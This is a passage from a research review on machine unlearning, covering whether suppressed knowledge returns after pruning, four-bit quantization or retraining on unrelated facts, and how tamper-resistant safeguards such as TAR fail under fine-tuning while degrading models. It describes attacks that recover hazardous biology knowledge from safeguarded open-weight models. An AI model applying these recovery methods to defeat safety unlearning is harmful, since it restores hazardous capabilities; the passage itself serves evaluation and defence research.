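The percentage of weights deleted is a poor measure of damage unless it comes with a description of how the weights were chosen. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) reports that removing about 1% of the channels in certain layers (a channel is a whole row or column of weights) lowered scores on SQuAD by 17.8 to 64.5 points. Jin and colleagues, however, could delete half of a model's weights before performance fell much on tasks that, like SQuAD, supply a passage containing the answer. They chose weights one at a time and adjusted the rest, which probably does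 much less harm than removing whole channels.

### Whether deleted concepts return

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested how well a model recovers when it is retrained after neurons are deleted. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to mark the names of people, places and organizations in news articles. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's score for finding names, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it rose to 0.915.

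After retraining, the concept of place names returned in a different part of the network. The last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names before pruning, but an earlier layer had the largest share after retraining. The neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to related words before. For example, one that originally responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

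This study is weak evidence that the deleted knowledge had survived. The retraining used the same labeled articles that had taught the model the task, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes. The remaining neurons may have relearned the task in two passes of retraining, helped by what they had learned in pretraining. The study did not include a comparison model that had never been taught the task, and it did not test independent facts. Recovery was also not specific to the chosen neurons. In DistilGPT2, another small model, random pruning did more harm than pruning the place-name neurons, and the model recovered from both.

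Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, tried to avoid this problem by leaving the compressed weights unchanged. They compressed Llama-7B to three bits per weight and asked whether the lost knowledge had been forgotten or only displaced. They reasoned that if it was displaced, a suitable prompt should restore it as well as retraining does. Learned prompts raised the model's average score on nine tasks from 57.6% to 58.8%, while training a small number of added weights raised it to 58.1% at best. They took this as strong support for displacement. But the gains are small, and a learned prompt contains hundreds of thousands of trained numbers, which could hold some of the information. Feng and colleagues raised the same objection to optimized prompts.

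### How rounding restores suppressed knowledge

Quantization provides better evidence, because rounding a model's weights can't teach it anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding an unlearned model's weights can undo the unlearning. The simplest kind of quantization replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ·round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

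N is the number of bits per weight, and Δ is the distance between neighboring values that the rounded weights can take. The largest weight in a group sets Δ for the whole group.

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8. With four bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.8/8, or 0.1. A weight of 0.40 stays at 0.40. If unlearning has moved it to 0.41, rounding returns it to 0.40 and the change is lost. With eight bits, Δ is 0.8/128, or 0.00625. The original weight still stays at 0.40, but 0.41 rounds to 0.4125, so the two weights remain different.

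A small change can also change which value a weight rounds to, though this is rare in practice. For example, a weight that moves from 0.445 to 0.455 rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that with four bits, more than 99.9% of weights round to the same value before and after standard unlearning.

Unlearning methods make small changes to protect the rest of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each with two kinds of retain term, on models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. After unlearning, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge. Rounding the weights to four bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to eight bits made little difference. Unlearning had reduced one model's overlap with the text of the Harry Potter books from 99.8 to 13.0, but four-bit rounding raised it to 75.6. With the same rounding, the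 original model scored 85.3 and a model that had never trained on the books scored 13.6.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, confirm the effect on the news articles, where retained knowledge rose from about 13% to 54% on average. They argue that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow region of the loss landscape where the model seems to have forgotten, and that any small disturbance can push them out of it. The rounding explanation predicts more specifically that the rounded unlearned model should behave like the rounded original. The scores on questions about the forgotten news articles fit this well. After rounding, the four models with retain terms scored between 50.1 and 53.7, close to the original model's 54.4 and far above the never-taught model's 36.0. Both explanations may be partly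 right.

Not every unlearned model reverts in this way. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), most of the forgetting survived four-bit rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also reduced the reversion by using a higher learning rate on selected parts of the network, although in one case the model's score on general trivia fell from 9.1 to zero. Forgetting that survives rounding doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, since the weights may only have moved by more than the rounding step.

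Two of the models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on news articles had collapsed. Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO each reduced the model's scores to zero on questions about both the forgotten and the retained articles. Four-bit rounding did not raise the gradient-ascent model's scores, but it raised the NPO model's to 25.4 on the forgotten articles and 27.9 on the retained ones. The 25.4 alone does not show that the targeted knowledge survived, because the model that was never taught the forgotten articles scored higher.

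A privacy test gives clearer evidence by comparing how well a model predicts the targeted articles with how well it predicts similar articles it has never seen. The never-taught model scores 0 by definition, and the original model scored −99.8. The collapsed NPO model scored 14.5 before rounding and −71.6 after it. Its weights must still have carried traces of the targeted articles, which rounding revealed without further training.

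Gradient ascent probably moved the weights too far for rounding to reverse, but that doesn't mean it removed the knowledge. Four-bit rounding also had no effect on the collapsed Yi-6B model, yet that model recovered through relearning on its retain set.

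## Whether survival means that knowledge is stored in many places

The collapsed NPO model still carried traces of the forgotten news articles, and rounding its weights was enough to reveal them. A fact can survive the loss of a model's general performance without being stored in several places. Duplicate storage could also explain why a fact survives, because damage would rarely reach every copy, but most studies of the internals of unlearned models support other explanations.

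### Four explanations

Suppose a model could state that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, stopped giving the date after unlearning, and gave it again after training on other dates. The date may have been stored redundantly, in several places that were each enough to produce it, and unlearning missed at least one. Storage may instead have been distributed, with many weights jointly encoding the date, and unlearning changed those weights without erasing it.

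Two other explanations for survival don't depend on how many places store the knowledge. The stored date may be intact while the later layers that should carry it to the output no longer work. This would affect every subject that relies on those layers, so it fits a model whose general performance has collapsed. Alternatively, the later layers may still work, but unlearning has added a small change that cancels the date before it reaches the output, which fits a model that fails only on the forget set.

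| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Redundant storage | The model still gives the fact after any one location stops working, and loses it only when all of them do |
| Distributed storage | Recall weakens gradually as damage increases, and restoring a single location is not enough |
| Broken path | The fact is readable in earlier layers, and repairing later layers brings back many subjects at once |
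| Thin mask | The neurons that supported the fact still do, and undoing a small change restores it |

These explanations can be true together, since a fact could be both distributed and masked. Redundancy has to be combined with one of the others, because if an intact copy were enough to produce the date and nothing blocked it, the model would never have stopped giving the date.

### Why a single copy can outlast general performance

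Suppose damage disables each part of a network independently with probability 0.3. An ability that needs ten parts survives with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. A fact stored in one part survives with probability 0.7. The model will almost certainly lose the ability but probably keep the fact, even though it has only one copy. Even if the fact's part is one of the ten that the ability needs, the probability that the fact is intact given that the ability has failed is (0.7 − 0.028)/(1 − 0.028), or about 0.69.

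If each part fails independently with probability 0.3, a fact with k copies in different parts survives with probability 1 − 0.3ᵏ, which is 0.91 for two copies and 0.97 for three. The survival of one fact is weak evidence of copying, because it is only 1.3 times as likely with two copies as with one. The share of many facts that survive would be more informative, but we would need to know the failure rate to interpret it. If each part failed with probability 0.1, 90% of facts with a single copy would survive, which is almost the same share as for facts with two copies at a failure rate of 0.3.

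Distributed storage can produce the same figures. If ten parts jointly hold a fact and any five are enough to produce it, the fact survives with probability 0.95, higher than with two complete copies. If all ten are needed, the probability is again 0.03.

Unlike this model, real unlearning targets the forget set, so the parts that hold the targeted facts should fail more often than others. General performance also doesn't always depend on a long chain of parts. The pruning experiments suggest that arithmetic does, but copying an answer from a passage does not.

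### Facts confined to half of a network

In Deeb and Roger's test of RTT on selectively hidden birthdays, the model first learned the birthdays while the second half of its layers was frozen, so only the first half stored them. Unlearning then changed only the second half, and RTT recovered most of the birthdays. They survived because unlearning left the layers that stored them unchanged.

Hiding the birthdays was harder than recovering them. Deeb and Roger had to search extensively for unlearning settings, and even the final settings worked only in some runs. They also had to restrict the loss to the numbers in each sentence. RTT then recovered the birthdays without repeated attempts.

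The birthdays may still have been stored in several copies within the first half, or spread over many of its weights. The experiment shows only that the facts can survive without a copy outside the layers that learned them. Ordinary unlearning can usually change more of the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether it also leaves stored facts intact.

### Which parts of the model unlearning changes

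Each layer of a language model has two main components. Attention fetches information from earlier tokens, and a component called the MLP processes the result. Researchers often describe the MLP as a memory whose output is a weighted sum:

M = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each v is a value vector, a fixed set of weights that makes certain words more likely. Each m is a coefficient that the model recalculates for each text. On this account, the value vectors store facts, and the coefficients determine which of them the model uses.

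Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used this division to work out what unlearning had changed. They made Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using either gradient difference or DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer some replies to others. They then put pieces of the original model back into the unlearned one, five consecutive layers at a time, and calculated

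Knowledge recovery score = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the squared difference between a model's output scores for the next token and the original model's, averaged over 30 tokens of each answer, with ten questions per concept. A score of 1 means the outputs match the original model's.

| Restored from the original model | Knowledge recovery score |
|---|---|
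| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle layers | above 0.3 |
| Attention outputs, late layers | above 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| MLP coefficients and attention outputs | above 0.9 at best |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it. The near-zero score for restoring value vectors is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the model multiplies each value vector by its coefficient, and restoring the original vectors achieves little while the coefficients are wrong. The high score for restoring coefficients is better evidence, because it came from combining the original coefficients with the unlearned model's own value vectors, which must still have worked.

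But those coefficients came from the original model, before unlearning. By the last few layers, that model has largely computed its answer, so the restored coefficients already contain it. The experiment therefore shows where unlearning changed the model, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model could still have produced the answer by itself.

Changing the last layers also affects other subjects. Hong and colleagues tracked four unlearning methods over successive passes through the training texts. The models' answers to unrelated questions moved away from the original ones along with their answers about the targeted concepts. Damage to the path from stored facts to answers would have this effect, and it could make general performance collapse without changing the facts themselves.

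A more direct sign of a broken path would be a fact that is readable in the middle of the network but missing at the end. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) looked for this in models unlearned by gradient ascent. At each layer, they ranked every token by how strongly the activations supported it as the next word. The first important token of the correct answer rose quickly in the middle layers, but it also ranked high in the final layers, so these models had forgotten little. Song and colleagues' search for the names of forgotten authors is better evidence, because they counted only cases where the model didn't give the name.

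Unlearning also changes image classifiers mostly at the end of the network. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, made a classifier unlearn 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They used CKA to compare its activations with those of the original model and of a model that was never taught those classes. With every method they used, the activations stayed closer to the original model's. Applying the methods to the last layer alone often gave much the same results as letting every layer change.

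Gradient ascent and training on random labels, by contrast, left activations that were little like those of either comparison model. Images from the forgotten classes, which had formed neat clusters, were now scattered among images from other classes. The idea that the knowledge stays intact behind an altered last layer doesn't describe these models well. It is also easier to hide a class in a classifier than a fact in a language model, since a classifier's last layer only matches features to labels.

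### Evidence for a thin mask

If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons that supported the right answer should support it less afterwards. *Erase or Hide?* tests this by estimating each neuron's influence on the answer:

Influence = h · ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The influence is positive if the neuron makes that answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The researchers compared the influences before and after unlearning in a Llama model with three billion weights. With most methods, positive influence shrank much less than negative influence grew. The neurons that had made the correct answers more likely mostly still did, but others now made them less likely.

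The formula measures only the effect of very small changes in activation, so it could misjudge a neuron's full contribution. The researchers therefore also added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages new negative influence, so that training reduces the positive influence instead. Accuracy on the forgotten questions fell to zero both with and without the penalty. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, the Llama model answered 48.1% of the remaining questions correctly without the penalty and 14.8% with it. A Qwen model of the same size answered 27.8% and 4.8%. The penalty also raised the score on the retain set, from 81.0 to 84.7 in the Llama model and from 62.1 to 75.9 in the Qwen model. Many of the percentages look like fractions of about twenty questions (4.76% is one in 21), so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is what we would expect if the new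 negative influence were masking the knowledge.

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, describe the mask as "cover layers": a few layers that change during unlearning and hide the knowledge left in the others. Their method tries to prevent such layers from forming, in four steps:

1. Unlearn the whole model by gradient difference.
2. Find the blocks of layers whose weights have the largest gradients on the forget set, leaving out the block at the very end.
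3. Put one of these blocks into the original model, freeze everything else, and run gradient difference on that block alone.
4. Return the block to the unlearned model and repeat with the next one.

On the Years data, ordinary gradient difference lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 63.2% to 25.9%, and RTT raised it to 68.3%. The block-by-block method also lowered accuracy to 25.9%, but RTT then raised it only to 36.0%. On WMDP-Deduped, accuracy after RTT was 62.4% for gradient difference and 38.8% for the block-by-block method. With invented birthdays in Zephyr-7B, however, the two methods ended up almost level, at 46.5% and 47.1%.

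Guo and colleagues interpret the lower recovery as more thorough removal. But a block trained while the rest of the model is frozen could learn to suppress the facts itself. Training several blocks in turn could then suppress the facts in several places, and RTT may miss facts hidden this way. Layered unlearning similarly reduced recovery without removing anything.

Deeb and Roger found little recovery of the invented birthdays after gradient difference. Guo and colleagues, however, lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on them to 23.5% with plain gradient ascent, and RTT raised it to 87.2%. The two studies may have used different unlearning settings or different versions of the dataset. Either way, the later result makes it less certain that gradient-based unlearning removes such facts.

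Xiao and colleagues provide a comparison in which the number of copies can hardly be the whole explanation. They unlearned the Years facts from Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, using ordinary RMU and a version with two additions (CIR and MCU) that steer the changes away from the dominant directions in the model's activations:

| Method | MMLU | Years, before RTT | Years, after RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
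| RMU + CIR + MCU | 57.2 | 31.7 | 33.7 |

Both versions started from the same model, so each fact had the same number of copies in both. They lost equal general performance and about the same amount of accuracy on the dates, but RTT restored the dates only in the version without steering. Steering might have helped unlearning reach more of the copies. A simpler explanation is that RMU on its own mostly changes directions that many texts share, and a little training on other dates reverses those changes.

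If the knowledge was only thinly masked, that would also explain why four-bit rounding restored so much of it in some models, since rounding erases small changes to the weights. These results show that suppression can account for a good deal of recovery without additional copies of the knowledge, though they don't rule out such copies.

### Evidence for redundancy

Language models have some backup mechanisms. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers while a model was recalling facts, and another layer often compensated for part of the loss. The weights had not changed, so the model must already have had more than one way to reach the answer.

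This self-repair can happen without a second copy of the knowledge. McGrath and colleagues also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the likeliest token. If such a layer lowers the score less when the score is already low, the model seems to repair itself without having stored anything twice. Two attention layers may also fetch the same fact from a single place, and erasing the fact there would disable both routes to it.

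Several mechanisms can also contribute to one answer. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some parts of the model raise the scores of many words associated with the Colosseum, while others raise the scores of countries in general. Both raise the score of "Italy", so it scores highest. Each contribution may be too weak to produce the answer alone, in which case the fact is distributed rather than stored redundantly, even if the right answer still scores highest after one contribution is disabled.

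Models may also store the same fact in different wordings. Wang, Jing and colleagues found that after unlearning, models still assigned reworded versions of the correct answers an average probability of 9% to 17%, depending on the method. The reworded answers may come from separate associations that unlearning missed. But the original answers had also largely survived, so both may equally come from one association that can produce several phrasings.

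After Lo and colleagues pruned and retrained a network, place names returned in a different part of it. This is weak evidence that the knowledge was stored in many places, since the retraining may have taught the concept again. Stronger evidence comes from models that keep giving an answer straight after a part is disabled. But those interventions are small, and a collapse may affect the main mechanism and its backups together.

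### Recovery in early neural networks

The effect that RTT exploits was known long before language models. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) trace it to a 1986 chapter by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. Hinton and David Plaut followed with an analysis a year later. In these experiments, a small network learned a set of associations, then partly lost them when it was trained on new ones. Retraining it on some of the original associations also improved its performance on the rest.

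Distributed storage explains why this can happen. Let w₀ be the weights at which a network gives every right answer, and w₁ the weights after damage. Retraining on some of the associations moves the weights to w₂, where those associations are right again. In a simple linear network, all the points where they are right form a flat surface, and w₀ lies on it. If retraining takes the shortest route to that surface, Pythagoras's theorem gives

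‖w₂ − w₀‖² = ‖w₁ − w₀‖² − ‖w₂ − w₁‖²

The weights therefore end up closer to their values before the damage, which on average helps the associations that were not retrained. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves that distributed storage necessarily leads to this kind of recovery, and that the recovery becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

Harvey and Stone argued that even training on an unrelated task should help. Their title imagines a student who has forgotten some French and improves by learning to ride a unicycle. Suppose damage has moved the weights a distance r in a random direction, and the weights for the new task lie at a distance d from the original ones. If d is greater than r, the probability that moving straight towards the new task never brings the weights closer to the original ones is

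q = ∫₀^θ sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ / ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ, where cos θ = r/d

and n is the number of weights. If d is about ten times r, q is 0.47 for a network with two weights but only about 0.001 for one with a thousand. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The new task therefore hardly ever lies far out in the direction of the damage, and moving towards it undoes a little of the damage on the way.

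The improvement is very likely but can be very small. If the directions are perpendicular, the closest the weights come to their original position is r·d/√(r² + d²). When d is ten times r, this is 0.995r, so training on the new task brings the weights at most half a percent closer to that position.

Harvey and Stone tested the prediction on a network with 100 hidden units that had learned 100 pairs of binary patterns. They damaged it either by training it on five new pairs or by adding random noise of similar size, then trained it on five more unrelated pairs. Each version had 380 runs:

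| Type of damage | Runs in which the original task improved after one pass | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training on new pairs | 63.4% | below 50% after the fifth pass |
| Random noise | 65.3% | above 50% for all 50 passes |

The effect was weaker than the geometry predicts, presumably because real training doesn't follow a straight line and damage from training isn't random. The counts also include improvements of any size.

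These early studies faced the re-teaching problem too. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) points out that earlier explanations had not properly separated recovery, which depends on what the network originally learned, from generalization, which does not. RTT uses independent facts to keep the two separate.

The geometry also suggests why distributed storage alone can't explain the results in language models. In a linear network with n weights and random damage, retraining on t independent associations removes, on average, a share t/n of the squared distance from the original weights. Deeb and Roger retrained a model with eight billion weights on 628 facts, so the share would be less than one ten-millionth. A language model is not linear, and a fact may constrain more than one combination of weights, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.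 Retraining on the 628 facts brought back nearly all the others, so unlearning must have concentrated its changes in a few directions that the facts have in common.

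## Whether lost capability is a sign that removal has succeeded

Retraining a model or inspecting its weights to check whether targeted knowledge remains takes work, whereas a few test scores are enough to show that its general performance has collapsed. It would be convenient if that collapse were also evidence that the knowledge was gone.

### How far a collapse should change an estimate

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change in terms of odds:

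Odds of removal after seeing a collapse = odds before × P(collapse | removed) / P(collapse | suppressed)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It is the share of models that collapse among those whose weights no longer carry the knowledge, divided by the share that collapse among those whose weights still do. A collapse is evidence that the knowledge was removed if the ratio is above 1, evidence that it wasn't if the ratio is below 1, and not evidence either way if the ratio is exactly 1.

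Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of 200 unlearned models have lost the targeted knowledge and the other 180 only suppress it. Ten of the 20 have collapsed, and so have 45 of the 180. Collapse is therefore twice as common after removal (50% compared with 25%), and this likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds of removal from 1:9 to 2:9. Of the 55 collapsed models, 10 have lost the knowledge, or 18% compared with 10% of all the models, and the other 45 still contain it.

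Harsh unlearning can make nearly every model collapse, whether or not the targeted facts survive. If 95% of models that lost the facts collapsed, and 90% of models that kept them did too, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06, and a collapse would barely change the odds that the facts were gone. People who find the inference from collapse convincing are probably thinking only of the first percentage, since a model that had lost everything would certainly collapse.

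Nobody has measured the real ratio, because that would require knowing which models have lost the knowledge. The ratio also depends on which models are counted. Among the repaired UNDO models, the ones that resisted relearning best also still worked, so a collapse would be evidence against removal. Among runs that differ only in learning rate, both collapse and removal are more likely at high rates, so the ratio should be above 1. It could be only slightly above 1, because the two Yi-6B models that collapsed after random-label unlearning had almost the same scores, yet only one recovered.

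### When every score is at the guessing rate

Suppose a collapsed model scores 25% on four-choice questions about the targeted subject. Removing the knowledge would produce that score, but this model scores about 25% on every subject, so it would do the same on this one even if its weights still contained all the answers. Once we know the model has collapsed, its low score on the targeted subject gives us no further evidence that the knowledge was removed.

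The same 25% on the targeted subject is better evidence of removal if the model scores 65% on other subjects. The model can evidently still read a question and pick an option, so its low score has something to do with the subject, though the knowledge may be suppressed rather than removed.

Laboratories deal with this problem by running a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance they are testing for. If the test finds nothing in that sample either, they discard the result. For an unlearned model, the control is a set of questions it should still answer correctly, and a collapsed model fails it.

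A broken model's score can depend only on its default answer. Siddiqui and colleagues rounded the weights of their image classifiers more and more coarsely until, at around eight bits, the classifiers collapsed. Most of them then labeled every picture an airplane. The forget set consisted of airplanes, so accuracy on it rose to 100%. That rise doesn't show that the classifiers remembered the forgotten pictures, and for the same reason a collapse to 25% doesn't show that a model has forgotten.

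### Broken models that pass safety tests

On a test of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, a wrong answer normally counts as a success. A model can therefore pass because it lacks the knowledge or because it replies in a form that the scoring program can't read.

This matters for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and can't stop anyone from training them further. One safeguard for such models is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It first scrambles the model's activations on the targeted subject, much as RMU does. Then it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the weights so that the attack will fail:

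Loss = λ₁·E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_retain(θ)

The first term is low if the model is still very uncertain about texts on the subject after a simulated attack, averaged over several kinds of attack. The second term preserves the model's other capabilities, and the two λs set the balance between the terms. In Llama 3 8B, TAR lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 70.5% to 28.1%. After the attacks tested, the TAR model's accuracy averaged 35.2%, whereas the RMU model's rose back to 64.9%.

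Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined two versions of this model that the developers had released. They ran them on a wider range of tasks than the developers had:

| Test | Before TAR | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
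| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |

Qi and colleagues attributed the near-zero scores to outputs that were often nonsensical. Models that could hardly do arithmetic any more lost only about ten points on MMLU, because it just requires choosing one of four letters. Version 2 also gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Its replies to 100 such questions had a perplexity of 16.4, measured with the older model GPT-2, compared with 3.8 before TAR and 5.0 for version 1.

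They also found that version 1's score on hazardous biology depended on how they read its answers. It scored about 25% when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters at the start of its reply. When they asked the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, the model mostly answered in sentences, and human readers and GPT-4o found the right option in more than 45% of the replies. The model had kept a good deal of the knowledge, and its low score was due to the test's format.

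The study doesn't establish that garbled text explains TAR's low scores on hazardous biology. Version 1 lost points because of the format, and its replies were readable. Version 2, whose biology replies were garbled, did no better in the chat format. Retraining provides the evidence that version 2 had kept the knowledge, as the best runs brought its accuracy above 60%. Most of that training used biology texts, which could have taught it something, but training on the retain set alone also restored much of the lost accuracy. With RepNoise, the other safeguard in the study, a hundred harmless examples were enough to undo much of the suppression.

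Some of the retraining runs on TAR failed. The gradients in the first few steps were enormous, and Qi and colleagues suspect that they changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. Missing knowledge is probably not the reason, because accuracy largely recovered in runs where training stayed stable. So a model can also collapse during the test, and anyone who looked only at the final score would count that as successful resistance.

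The damage also did not make the model safer in general. The original model complied with 22.2% of the harmful requests in one collection, while version 1 complied with 58.3% and version 2 with 32.2%. TAR's training had apparently weakened the model's tendency to refuse.

### The defenders' reply, and a score that counts both

Tamirisa and colleagues accept that damaging a model does not by itself count as success. They note that overwriting a model with noise would make it very resistant to tampering but also useless, so an evaluation has to measure what the model can still do. They report that TAR lowers scores on retained subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, and they present this as a trade-off that later work could improve. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined. In a later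 version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps and concede that some kinds of fine-tuning still defeat the method.

This is a fair position, but measuring capability only helps if the test would detect a collapse. They measured retained knowledge with MMLU, the test in the table above on which the damage is hardest to see.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose combining the two requirements by multiplication. They retrain a model on hazardous biology and, every hundred steps, calculate

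Score = safety × capability

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score at each step is the product of the two, and the final result is in effect the average of this score over 500 steps of retraining. Multiplying before averaging matters because a model could be safe but broken for the first half of the retraining, then capable but unsafe for the second. Its separate averages for safety and capability would both be respectable, even though it was never safe and useful at the same time.

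TAR came last of the eleven models. Its safety averaged 0.917, the sort of figure a developer might advertise, but its capability averaged only 0.144. (The paper gives the combined score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. Llama 3.1 8B without any such defense scored 0.316.)

A safety score of 0.917 means that the model got about 8% of the biology questions right, while random guessing would have given it 25%. Most likely it often produced no answer that the scoring program could read. It was probably not using retained biology knowledge to avoid the right answers, because it also scored below chance on general questions.

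Multiplication keeps a broken model from winning. It doesn't measure removal, as some made-up cases show:

| Made-up model | Safety | Capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives a readable answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guesses on every question | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Knows everything, including the targeted subject | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Fails only on the targeted subject | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

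The guesser and the model that knows everything get the same score. The last row would be the same for removal and for perfect suppression, and only the retraining could show which had occurred. In the actual results, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defense against tampering, ranked first.

### Missing knowledge without damage

A model's general performance does not have to collapse for it to lack a body of knowledge, because developers can leave the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text from which they had filtered hazardous biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A more selective version used a small classifier to recheck some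 of the suspect documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests outside biology. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change their scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when the forbidden subject comes up.

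These models also passed a kind of positive control. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they could understand the questions and lacked only the facts. After the researchers added circuit breaking, the models failed even when the prompt contained the answer. A wrong answer from such a model isn't evidence that it lacks the knowledge, because it would have answered wrongly even if it had the knowledge. The same comparison would be an easy way to check any model that has done badly after unlearning.

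Filtering shows that a model can lack hazardous biology knowledge and still be as good at other things. It doesn't show that the knowledge can be removed from a trained model without making it worse, because filtering keeps the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size of model and one subject, and they stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biology. Larger models may be able to work out more of the missing facts from the remaining data.

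### Forgotten pictures that came back

Damage can be even a weak sign of removal only if something connects the two, and the best candidate is how far unlearning moves the weights. The clearest evidence for this connection comes from Siddiqui and colleagues' work on image classifiers. The connection is hard to study in language models because nobody can list every text from which a model learned a given fact. A small classifier learns from a known set of labeled pictures, and researchers can retrain it without some of them in only a few hours.

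Their main experiments used a network with about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. For the forget set, they chose 500 atypical airplanes, which classifiers tend to get wrong unless trained on them. As with the independent facts in RTT, the model can't easily infer the right labels for these pictures from the others. Forgetting a picture of an ordinary airplane would make no visible difference, because a classifier that had never seen the picture would still recognize the airplane.

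A classifier never taught the atypical airplanes got slightly under half of them right. Several unlearning methods brought the original classifier down to about the same level, so by this measure they had succeeded. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the classifiers for ten passes on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. The never-taught classifier stayed just below 50%, but classifiers unlearned with random labels, circuit breaking, or SCRUB (a method that pushes a model's predictions on the forget set away from its original ones) rose to nearly 100%.

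The networks therefore can't have learned the right labels from the retain set. The result also held when the forget set came from all ten classes. Recovery was somewhat weaker when new pictures of the same kind replaced the retain set, so retraining seems to work better with data the network has seen before.

A common privacy test had not detected the problem. The test uses a classifier's losses to predict whether a picture was in the training data, and random guessing would be right half the time. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, slightly less often than for the never-taught classifier. TAR, which Siddiqui and colleagues adapted to classifiers, did not make methods resistant if they weren't already.

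### Distance, and the path between two models

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable classifiers had hardly moved. To check, they measured the distance between the original weights w and the unlearned weights w′:

Distance = √Σ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)²

The sum measures the change across every weight in the network. Methods whose forgotten pictures came back had changed the weights only a little, while those that best resisted recovery had changed them the most.

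Their other measure, linear mode connectivity, concerns what lies between the two models. Mix the weights in proportions set by t, which runs from 0 to 1:

w(t) = (1 − t)·w + t·w′

At t = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. If the mixed models work well at every t, the two ends are linearly connected. If accuracy collapses somewhere in the middle, there is a barrier between them, and they are probably separate solutions to the same task. There was a barrier between the original classifier and the never-taught one, even though both had started training from the same random weights. There was no barrier between the original and SCRUB's classifier.

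This suggests why training on the retain set restored the classifier's ability to recognize the forgotten pictures. The original weights are a good solution for the retain set, so if the classifier has moved only a short way from them, with no barrier of high loss in between, training can easily return it to them and restore what it had forgotten. Once the classifier has moved far enough, training will lead it to a different solution nearby.

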